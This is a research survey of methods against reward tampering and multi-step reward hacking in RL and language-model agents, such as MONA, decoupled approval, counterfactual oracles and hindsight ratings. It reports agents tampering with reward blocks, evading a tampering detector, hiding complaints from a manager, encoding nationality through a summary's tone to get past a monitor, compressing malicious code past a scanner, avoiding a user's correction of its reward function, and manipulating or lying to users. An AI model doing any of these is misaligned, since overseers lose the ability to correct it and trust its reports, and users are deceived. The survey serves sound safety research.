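To test the method with neural networks, the team used REALab, a 3D simulation built by an overlapping group at DeepMind. Simulated environments normally send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulation can affect. REALab instead stores each score as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading for the rest of the episode.

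In the main task, an agent moves around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door with a large apple worth 10 behind it. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. It gave no penalty for touching the blocks, since a real overseer may not recognize every kind of tampering.

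The team counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed scores ever differed by more than 10. The results are averages over two random seeds:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL on observed rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
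| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary RL on uncorrupted rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its rate shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradient matched this rate. Decoupled Q-learning tampered twice as often, perhaps because its correction works less well with neural networks. Without the correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes.

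Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The ordinary RL agent was based on Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the other Q-learning agents. Moving from ordinary RL to approval with a one-step horizon cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it further, to 12%. The first step both shortened the horizon and introduced scores from a network that could solve the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 52-point drop was due to myopia alone. The second step changed only whether the score was about the action taken, so the further 14-point drop was due to decoupling. For policy gradient, decoupling cut tampering by 12 points and barely changed the return.

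The agents' behavior fits this division. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with coupled approval collected apples until its route brought it next to a block, then picked up or threw the block and went back to collecting apples. It never detoured to reach a block, because a detour would have been rewarded only at a later step. The agents with decoupled approval walked past the blocks.

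How much decoupling adds to myopia therefore depends on whether the agent gets chances to tamper during its normal work. A warehouse robot may never come near the computer that stores its scores, while a purchasing agent works in the same system as its manager all day. Longer steps also make such chances more common. Uesato and colleagues point out that one high-level action can set off a long series of smaller ones, some of which may alter the feedback. A MONA developer would therefore need decoupling more if each step lasted an hour than if each step were a single command.

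Decoupling may be unnecessary if the overseer recognizes tampering and disapproves of it. In a second REALab task, the team trained the approving network with a penalty for tampering. All agents trained on its approval, whether coupled or decoupled, then tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary RL.

Penalizing detected tampering under ordinary RL worked much less well. The team trained a detector that caught every tampering episode of an agent it had not seen, then ended an episode whenever the detector was more than 50% confident of tampering. An agent trained under this rule learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without being stopped.

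There seems to be no published test of decoupled approval on a language-model agent. The method would be easy to try, since a model can write two commands from the same context, one for the program to run and one for the overseer to score. But the REALab agents needed about 100 million steps, far more than people could score, so a realistic test would need an AI overseer or a much more efficient learner.

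### What decoupling asks of the overseer

The proofs assume the overseer's approval is accurate. If the overseer prefers the wrong action, decoupled training teaches the agent to take that action. The REALab overseer was accurate because it had already learned the task from the true rewards, which the designers of a new agent normally can't provide.

The overseer also has to judge actions that the agent doesn't take. When scoring a taken action, a manager can look at the order the agent placed, but for a query the manager has only the proposal and has to imagine the rest. MONA already asks for judgments made without later results, so this adds less to the overseer's work than it would in training on outcomes. But decoupling means the overseer can't be shown the page that opens after a click, since the page for a query never opens. It also means MONA's instantaneous reward can't be used, because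 the environment rewards only what the agent did. Farquhar and colleagues regard decoupled approval as similar to MONA but think it relies on stronger assumptions.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the overseer only has to avoid rewarding tampering and doesn't need to penalize it. If the purchasing agent proposes to edit the score file, the manager needs to see only that this doesn't help with purchasing, not that it would corrupt the training. But decoupling protects the score and not the judgment behind it, so a manager misled by the proposal itself would still give it a high score.

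Equal corruption is the least realistic assumption, and Uesato and colleagues call it too strong for many real settings. But some limit on corruption has to be assumed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that no agent can do well if corruption may take any form. Its example is a robot that gets high reward for standing in the shower. The robot might conclude that the shower corrupts its reward and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

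Decoupling does tolerate some unequal corruption. Suppose that tampering overwrites the score with 10 instead of adding 10 to it. At p = 0.1, a query about the task averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and a query about tampering averages 1.0. The difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.9, but the task still scores higher.

This calculation assumes that the file recovers after each step. If a single edit overwrites every later score, all queries get 10 from then on and the agent learns nothing more. Shah made a related objection to the experiments, which put the blocks back in place at the start of each episode. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, but it has no effect until the agent tries tampering. This is enough when each act does a little damage and only repeated tampering would be serious. It doesn't help against an action that is unacceptable even once, such as rewriting the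 reward function's code. Shah thought the benefit might come sooner for advanced systems that reason about what training rewards, because they might never try tampering.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Three related schemes use other methods to stop an agent from gaining by influencing its feedback. One, the counterfactual oracle, applies to AI that only answers questions. If such a system is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it can gain by making forecasts that come true because people believe them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads.

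With some small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the AI for accuracy. In all other cases the AI gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the mechanism hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The AI maximizes its reward by giving the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing from manipulating readers, because it earns nothing whenever there are any.

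Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's forecast is less accurate once people have read it, but they can learn from it what the company would have earned if no forecast had been published.

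The method needs questions that an automatic system can settle without anyone seeing the AI's answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, researchers must be ready to test it even when the answer is hidden. After hiding one AI's answer, they also must not ask a second AI the same question, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second's answer. The AI learns only from the hidden answers, which must be rare for it to be very useful. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides answers only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

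An agent that acts can't use this scheme directly, because hiding an action would mean not carrying it out, which would leave no result to measure. Decoupled approval uses the overseer's judgment of the query instead, so it loses the check against real outcomes that makes the oracle's forecasts trustworthy.

### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Path-specific objectives reward an agent for results but exclude any reward it gains by influencing something the designers want to protect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a thing delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to exploit on purpose. Examples are users' political beliefs and the mechanism that produces an agent's reward. The agent receives the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it does under some default behavior.

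In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designers compute the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

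For the purchasing agent, the delicate part would be who receives the supplier mail. The firm would compute the savings as if suppliers could still reach the manager. Placing the order as asked (A) would then earn 1.0. Routing the mail through the agent (B) would earn −0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9, so training would reinforce A even over the full length of the task. This would keep more of the benefit of learning from results than MONA does. But the firm would need to know how much it would have saved if complaints had reached it, which B hides. The three researchers note that experiments can't generally measure such effects over more than one time step, so designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions.

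Removing an agent's incentive to change something also doesn't prevent it from changing. The team trained a recommendation system in simulation, rewarding it for clicks and treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations shifted their preferences somewhat.

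Decoupled approval is a special case of the same framework, in which the scoring mechanism is the delicate part and the default behavior is a second, independent draw from the agent's own policy. Another special case freezes the delicate part as it is now. When that part is the reward function, this is called current-reward-function optimization.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

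An agent of this kind predicts the future that each plan would bring about and evaluates it with its current reward function. A plan to rewrite the function so that it always returns the maximum gains nothing from the rewrite, because the agent still evaluates the plan with the old function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and show that it has two versions that behave very differently.

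In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by standing on certain squares. An ordinary RL agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects them all.

An agent that uses its present function and considers how its future self will behave avoids the user, because a correction would lead its future self to collect diamonds, which its present function counts as worthless or worse. It leaves the function alone and gathers rocks. The other version plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the squares that change the function, so it accepts the correction and gathers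 diamonds.

Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. The guarantee for the second version also fails if the reward function affects the world in other ways. For example, an agent might have an incentive to alter its function to convince others that it will cooperate.

Shah saw decoupled approval as a way to bring this idea into deep RL, where an agent usually learns an action's score only after taking it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a different method, which treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. The method trains one copy of the agent with the experience and another without it, then evaluates both using the agent's current estimates of reward. It keeps the experience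 only if the copy that learned from it does at least as well. To save computing time, it makes this comparison only when the observed reward differs noticeably from what the agent expected.

In one environment, an agent is supposed to push a box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time something presses it. An ordinary agent keeps pressing the cell and moves the box down. An agent trained with the new method rejects the experiences that would teach it to do this, and keeps pushing the box up. Across four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each, the new method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards.

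The method depends on starting with experience that contains no hacks. In the grid tasks, an agent exploring at random soon finds the hack, so the team first trained the agent in a version of each environment with the hack removed. Removing the hack requires knowing what it is. In the robot tasks, random movements provided suitable starting experience because they rarely triggered the fault.

The purchasing firm could use records from before its agent had access to supplier mail. If the agent's estimates then predicted savings of 1.0 no matter who received the mail, the recorded 1.6 would trigger a comparison. The copy that had learned to take over the mail would score 0.9 against 1.0, and the program would discard the experience. But the estimates might instead predict that controlling the mail produces real savings, since the old records contain no cases that would show otherwise.

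## Where the overseer's forecast comes from, and how outcomes leak back in

MONA prevents multi-step hacks only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. If an overseer forecast later rewards perfectly and used that forecast as the approval, rᴬ, then rᴬ would equal γE[v(s′)], the value term that MONA removes from ordinary RL. MONA would then be the same as ordinary RL, as Filan pointed out to Lindner, and training on single steps would reinforce the same hacks as training on whole tasks.

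Suppose the purchasing manager scores each action by forecasting the savings that the accounts will show. Accurate forecasts are 1.0 for placing the order as asked (A) and 1.6 for routing supplier messages through the agent (B). Subtracting 0.1 for B's delay leaves totals of 1.0 and 1.5, so training reinforces B. These are the same returns that made ordinary RL favor B. The forecast brings the same information into the score for step 1, even though no reward passes back from step 2. Outcome leakage occurs when information about results enters scores that an overseer was supposed to give in advance.

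Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on observing an action's consequences. This excludes most automatic ways of labeling steps, including Math-Shepherd's method of completing the solution repeatedly from each step. They allow hand-written rules, models trained on human preferences, and AI raters that look for signs of sound reasoning or practical sense.

### Six ways to produce approval

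Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the purchasing agent, with B's delay included, they could give these totals:

| How the firm produces the approval | Outcome information in it | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager predicts how they would finish the task themselves | None | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The manager predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | None | 0.9 | 0.5 |
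| A prediction market or research team forecasts the recorded savings | An expert forecast | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| The manager finishes the task in a simulator | The manager's simulated result | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent's simulated result | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| The agent finishes the real task, and the manager copies its reward | The actual result | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A manager who imagines finishing the task personally would settle the bills honestly, and so expects savings of 1.0 whoever receives the mail. B loses because of the delay. Training can still reinforce an action that misleads the manager within a single step, but not one that prepares a trick the manager would never carry out. The agent also gets no credit for setting up a good plan that the manager couldn't complete.

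The manager needs less skill to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, because the manager has to see why the action helps but doesn't have to be able to follow it up. The manager still doesn't watch what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of forecast to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 in the earlier MONA example were also forecasts of this kind.

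B can still win if the manager finishes the task in a simulator, even though the agent's own later behavior plays no part. After B, the simulated suppliers send their complaints to the agent's mailbox, so the manager finds none on file and may book disputed discounts in good faith. The savings of 1.3 in the table are based on the assumption that the manager books half of the disputed amount this way. B wins if the share is above a sixth. The construction rules out hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but it rewards the agent for nudging the overseer into completing the others.

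If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has the same incentives as in ordinary RL. A flawed simulator removes the incentive to exploit whatever it leaves out. For instance, if the simulated suppliers never dispute a bill, the agent gains nothing by controlling their mail, and B loses by 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing, but note that a developer could just as well run ordinary RL in the simulator.

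Filan had imagined an AI that makes a mildly intoxicating chemical, which puts its overseer in an approving mood. Lindner replied that simulation would help here too, because an overseer who only watched this happen in a simulation would be more skeptical than one who had already taken the chemical. Similarly, a manager who read the simulated supplier mail would find the disputes and mark B down. This works only if the manager examines how the savings came about, because a manager who looks only at the final figure gives B 1.6.

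Copying the reward from the real task has no safety benefit at all. It is ordinary RL with an extra person in the loop.

### Forecasters who see the score but not the trick

A prediction market lets traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future result, so the price serves as a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list these markets as a possible source of approval, since developers can use slow and expensive forecasts during training. They also explain how a market could fail in their loan task.

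Suppose some traders notice a trace of the applicant's nationality in a summary and realize that the agent will pick it up and make a decision that matches the biased label. They bid the price up from 0.4, the fair agent's average, towards 1. The overseer passes the price on as approval and reinforces the hidden message without knowing it exists. The traders are doing their job, because they are paid to predict the score, whether or not the agent deserves it.

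Lindner thought a market might still work if every trader were as unaware of such tricks as the overseer. That condition is hard to meet, because traders profit from noticing what others miss. A commissioned research team is more promising, because the overseer can ask it to explain its forecast. But the overseer must then ensure that the team reports anything objectionable it finds.

Filan drew the more general conclusion that better foresight can make an overseer more dangerous before it makes the overseer safer. A purchasing manager who has no idea that B raises the recorded savings gives it a mediocre score, and one who sees that B raises them by hiding disputes gives it a bad score. The dangerous manager correctly expects higher savings but doesn't see where they come from, and so gives B a high score.

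Lindner considered this middle position unlikely for a person who imagines the steps one by one, because predicting the result that way normally means understanding the path to it. Filan replied that an overseer could predict the result without understanding the path if the agent proposed to hand part of its work to another optimizer, such as a company or a computer program. For example, if the purchasing agent wanted to hire a collections firm and pay it by recorded savings, the manager could be confident that savings would rise without knowing how the firm would raise them. Lindner agreed that approving the proposal for this reason includes the outcome reward in the approval in advance, and he had no general way to prevent it. Filan added that a rule against creating optimizers would be hard to apply, since even talking with a friend is a little like making one.

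The middle position may be more common than Lindner suggests. Managers often approve proposals based on a projected figure that someone else calculated.

### A frozen model decides the loans

Farquhar and colleagues tested one kind of leakage directly by replacing the monitor's rating in the loan task with an outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent got no credit in step 1 for its own later decision.

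The dependence on nationality came back, although MONA had prevented it when the monitor supplied the approval. The agent had quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described Welsh applicants, whom the biased labels always mark as accepted, more favorably than English ones, and the frozen model responded to the tone.

The paper's printed examples of this technique come from agents trained with ordinary RL. In one, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The summary for the Welsh version mentions a "very low debt-to-income ratio". The summary for the English version has the same figures but warns that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". Other unfavorable summaries cite the lack of a credit history as a concern, although none of the applications included one. A monitor looking for references to nationality would not flag any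 of these sentences.

The frozen model only had to react predictably to a gloomy summary, without trying to cooperate. Suppose it decides correctly 60% of the time from neutral summaries, for an average reward of 0.2. If slanted wording raises its accuracy to 90%, the average approval rises to 0.8, and training on step 1 alone reinforces the slant. The purchasing simulator has the same weakness, since an honest manager there completes the agent's hack by booking discounts that nobody seems to dispute.

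A frozen model would be harder to steer through a complicated plan than through a decision that depends on one fact. But the test shows that a short horizon gives no protection when the approval comes from a result.

### Step scores from rollouts and world models

Many recent methods for training agents use scores of this kind on purpose. Their designers mostly want better performance, and information about results helps them get it.

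One approach is to score each step by averaging the final rewards of many runs that continue from it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trains a model to predict these averages and uses it to improve the agent. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, 3-billion-parameter models trained this way beat baselines that used GPT-4o. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines part of its step score as the expected probability of success after an action if the agent keeps its current policy. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a chatbot's reply by simulating the conversations that might follow. If any of these scores were used as approval, MONA would reinforce B.

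Some methods also use a second policy. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one that combines the current model's chance of reaching the right answer with a measure of how much the step helps a separate reference model. This measure resembles the loan test's use of a frozen model.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that agents in real use often can't repeat a step, because nobody can take back a sent email or a deleted file. It proposes deriving the value of each action from the difference between an agent trained by RL and the reference model it started from. This needs no new runs, but the scores still reflect the results of the old ones. If RL on recorded savings had taught the first agent to take over supplier mail, the comparison would rate the takeover highly. A MONA developer who used these scores as approval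 would pass the hack on to the next agent.

A world model, which predicts an action's outcome, also avoids repeated runs. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), agents propose solutions to research problems and are rewarded for the results a language model predicts, because running every experiment would take too much computing power. The paper treats each prediction as the real result plus a limited bias and random noise.

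The errors matter because training favors policies that exploit them. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy can find situations that a world model predicts wrongly and earn high simulated returns that it can't reproduce in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon" within which developers can avoid a milder form of the problem. Simulator errors therefore add new hacks to those the reward already allows, which remain possible even in an accurate simulator.

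Looking only a short way ahead limits both problems, and it may not hurt performance much. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) scores a chatbot's replies by simulating what happens to the user over the next few turns. Two turns worked best. One turn missed delayed effects, and longer simulations added noise from later replies. A manipulative reply whose benefit appears only after five turns would gain nothing from a two-turn score. The method in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) scores each stretch of an agent's work partly by the user's next reaction, which is an even shorter horizon. But it also credits every stretch with the verified final result, so the reward still covers the full horizon.

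### Overseers that learn from results

Outcomes can also leak into the scores slowly, even if the overseer gives every score before the agent acts. A firm that trains a purchasing agent for years will want the overseer's forecasts to improve, and the obvious way to do that is to update the overseer on past results.

Suppose the approval comes from a model that predicts savings, which the firm trains on its records and updates every quarter. At first the agent chooses B in 1% of orders and hasn't yet learned to exploit its control of the mail, so recorded savings are 1.0 after either action. The approval model predicts 1.0 for both, and MONA reinforces A. But the reward for step 2 favors booking disputed discounts whenever the agent has the mail, and over the quarter the agent learns to do so. There are 48 orders a day for 60 working days, or 2,880 in total. The agent takes control of the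 mail in up to 29 of them, and the later ones have recorded savings of 1.6.

| Quarter | Predicted savings after A | Predicted savings after B | MONA total for A | MONA total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second, with the model updated on the latest records | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the second quarter, MONA reinforces B. In each round, the overseer forecasts how well the previous policy would do after an action, and training then improves on that policy by one step. Repeating this process is called policy iteration, a standard way of doing ordinary RL. Each round moves credit back one step further, as each pass of value iteration does.

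A hack whose ten steps all depend on the later ones could take ten rounds to appear. That is two and a half years with quarterly updates, but only about two days with updates every five hours, the interval at which Cursor has released new versions of its coding agent. The risk depends more on the number of rounds than on the time they take, so a firm can't judge it from the length of a step or the horizon of a single training run.

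Outcomes can also leak back in through people, without any software. A manager who reads the quarterly accounts may notice that orders go well when the agent handles the mail, and start to approve of letting it do so. The firm can also cause a leak by choosing between finished models according to how much each one saves.

Research agents already use forecasts that are updated with experimental results. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the method that replaces experiments with predictions keeps its world model frozen but rescales the predictions at every training step to fit some real runs. The rescaling never reverses the order of two predictions, so it adds rather little information about outcomes. The paper's own method adds more by testing a few of the most promising proposals and putting the results in the records its world model uses, which can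 change the order of later proposals. In *JANUS* (2026), a world model estimates the value of research actions before anyone carries them out, and experimental results keep updating the estimates.

These designers have a good reason to update the forecaster, because a frozen one keeps its errors and an agent in training will find them. A firm using MONA faces the same problem, but it can choose which results to learn from. For example, it could telephone a random sample of suppliers and ask whether they accept the recorded discounts. The audited savings after B would be 1.0, so an approval model trained on them would become more accurate without learning to favor the takeover. But the audit costs money, and it protects only against the kinds of false result that somebody has thought to check.

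### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues left for future work the measurement of how safety varies with the way approval is constructed. Heath began this work in March 2026 by replacing the exactly computed approval in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers trained on sample games. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to a game with the intended result, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hacked game. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

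In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it pushed in exactly one box in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for using all 50 moves without pushing in a box.

The zero is weak evidence of safety, as Heath says, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The run used one random seed and lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a hacking one. None of Heath's other learned-approval runs, which lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, returned to heavy hacking either.

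The classifiers also had an advantage that a real overseer would lack, because their training data distinguished hacked games from proper ones. MONA is supposed to work when nobody can tell the difference. A classifier trained on the observed score would have learned that two boxes are better than one. Heath lists approval based on simulated results as future work, so the frozen-model test remains the only direct evidence on that part of the range.

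### The case for hindsight

Keeping results away from the overseer also has a drawback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that advance ratings encourage an AI to mislead the people who give them, and that evaluators should see the consequences before rating. The argument concerns chatbots that give advice. When a user rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation, the rating depends on the user's prediction of how things will turn out, which the chatbot has just influenced.

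In one experiment, researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot knew the price and eight features of each of three products, and the shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. In the standard version, a large language model played the shopper and rated the conversation immediately. In the hindsight version, the model also simulated the purchase and learned whether the product met the requirement before giving its rating. When none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that they did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings admitted that they didn't.

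The team then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people online. True utility is 0 if the person buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
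| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but those who used the one trained on immediate ratings were worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. In tests with simulated shoppers, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters reached a true utility of −0.71 with immediate ratings and 0.18 when a model ten times larger simulated the outcomes. It still reached 0.12 when the small model simulated them itself. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes and has no incentive to try.

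They also prove that hindsight over N steps estimates the difference in utility between two policies with an error of at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 with 50 steps. The proof takes for granted that the evaluator sees the user's real rewards during those steps.

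Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method addresses sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, but that hindsight lets agents gain reward from multi-step hacks again, as in the frozen-model test. For future systems far more capable than people, they consider it safer to keep outcomes out of approval and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers AI assistance.

The two sets of results are compatible because the agents can influence different things. A chatbot can lie about a television but can't change its resolution, so the outcome is a reliable check on what the chatbot said. The purchasing agent can change the evidence, so a manager who rated B in hindsight would see savings of 1.6 and no complaints. A simulator wouldn't help the manager in the way it helps the shoppers, because it would have to include the agent's action, which produces the false savings.

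For an agent that can do both kinds of harm, the firm could use hindsight where the agent has no influence over the result. For example, the warehouse can check whether the delivered goods match the agent's description without asking the agent. But if the agent reads the suppliers' mail, it could influence what the firm learns about their satisfaction. Neither team tried combining the two methods this way, or compared them on a task where an agent can both mislead its overseer in one step and prepare a hack for a later one.

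## Which rewards for influence remain

An overseer can reward an agent for gaining influence without ever seeing the results. The agent may win approval dishonestly within a single step, or the overseer may approve of giving the agent more control because the likely results look good. An agent can also learn to seek influence in other training, and a company can favor influence by keeping whichever agents report the best results.

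### Winning approval within one step

MONA still rewards the purchasing agent for misleading its manager. Suppose a false claim about duplicate orders raises the manager's approval of taking over the supplier mail from 0.6 to 1.1. Taking over the mail then earns the agent 1.0, after a deduction of 0.1 for the delay, while placing the order as asked earns 0.9. Decoupled approval doesn't prevent this, because the manager reads the same claim in the query.

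Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to be less dangerous than longer ones, because developers can choose steps too small to do much harm and because a single-step hack is more likely to produce useless behavior than an attempt to gain resources. In a comment on their post, a reader asked whether training would simply produce actions that look good to the judges. A MONA coauthor replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of a click on "Menu", but would then approve of going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This answer works for mistakes the overseer can still notice. Once the agent controls the supplier mail, however, the manager no longer receives the complaints that might lead to reversing the decision.

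MONA's protection also depends on how much the agent does in one step. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make a profit using a computer, which discovers that it can send ransomware by email. The developers scan outgoing code, and ordinary RL might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA not to teach this, because compressing the code wouldn't look like progress to the overseer. This is convincing if compressing and sending the code are separate steps. If one step covers both, and the penalty for being caught by the scanner counts towards that step's reward, compression avoids the penalty immediately and MONA reinforces it.

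Experiments with chatbots show how much manipulation training can produce over very short conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version and updated the model to favor the best-rated ones. It learned the following behavior within a few rounds:

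| Simulated task | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | 1 | To encourage violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | To report a failed booking as successful, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers, so that users more often went ahead |

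A one-step horizon would change nothing in the first two tasks, because they have no later reward to remove. In the advice task, the user tries the risky action between ratings, and a pleasant experience can raise the next rating. MONA would not credit the advice for that later rating, but the chatbot could still gain by pleasing the user immediately.

In another experiment with the therapy-like task, the team made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot saw descriptions that suggested which users were gullible or dependent, and it learned to encourage harm only in conversations with them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit, since a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it. The purchasing agent, however, always has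 the same manager, so training could teach it which arguments that manager accepts.

Stricter feedback helped in some tasks and backfired in others. When GPT-4o-mini vetoed harmful conversations before they entered the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Making ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy task, although it improved the test scores.

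The team used small models from 2024 and designed the simulated users to be exploitable. The results show what can happen when models are trained on exploitable ratings, but not how often real people give such ratings. They also don't show that short horizons are safer than long ones. The team tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was too unstable for a fair comparison.

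More recent evidence from real users also suggests that people sometimes reward an AI for influencing them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked the AI for permission to make basic decisions. Others sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few users later regretted sending messages it had drafted.

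In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The team also tested a preference model, which predicts human preferences and supplies rewards in training. Although its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Sharma and colleagues note that the users' ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to the AI. Whether or not they do, an AI can gain lasting influence over a person through replies that are each rated well immediately, so removing the credit for later ratings would not be enough to prevent it.

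One proposal for improving single-step judgments, raised in the discussion of MONA, is to have two AI debaters argue over which of two possible next steps is better until a human rater is convinced. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater. The rater would mark down any leap in reasoning that they couldn't follow, even a correct one. For the purchasing agent, one debater could ask for evidence of the duplicate orders. This would make the false claim less likely to succeed, provided the debater could check the records without relying on the agent.

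### Approving a result without seeing how it comes about

An agent may not need to lie to be rewarded for gaining influence if the overseer misjudges where a step leads. Farquhar and colleagues trace part of their concern about MONA's lack of guarantees to the 2020 post *Arguments against myopic training* by Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval. Ngo argued that an overseer who can train a capable agent must be able to predict how the agent's actions contribute to good results. The overseer's approval will then reinforce gaining power whenever power leads to those results, much as an outcome reward would.

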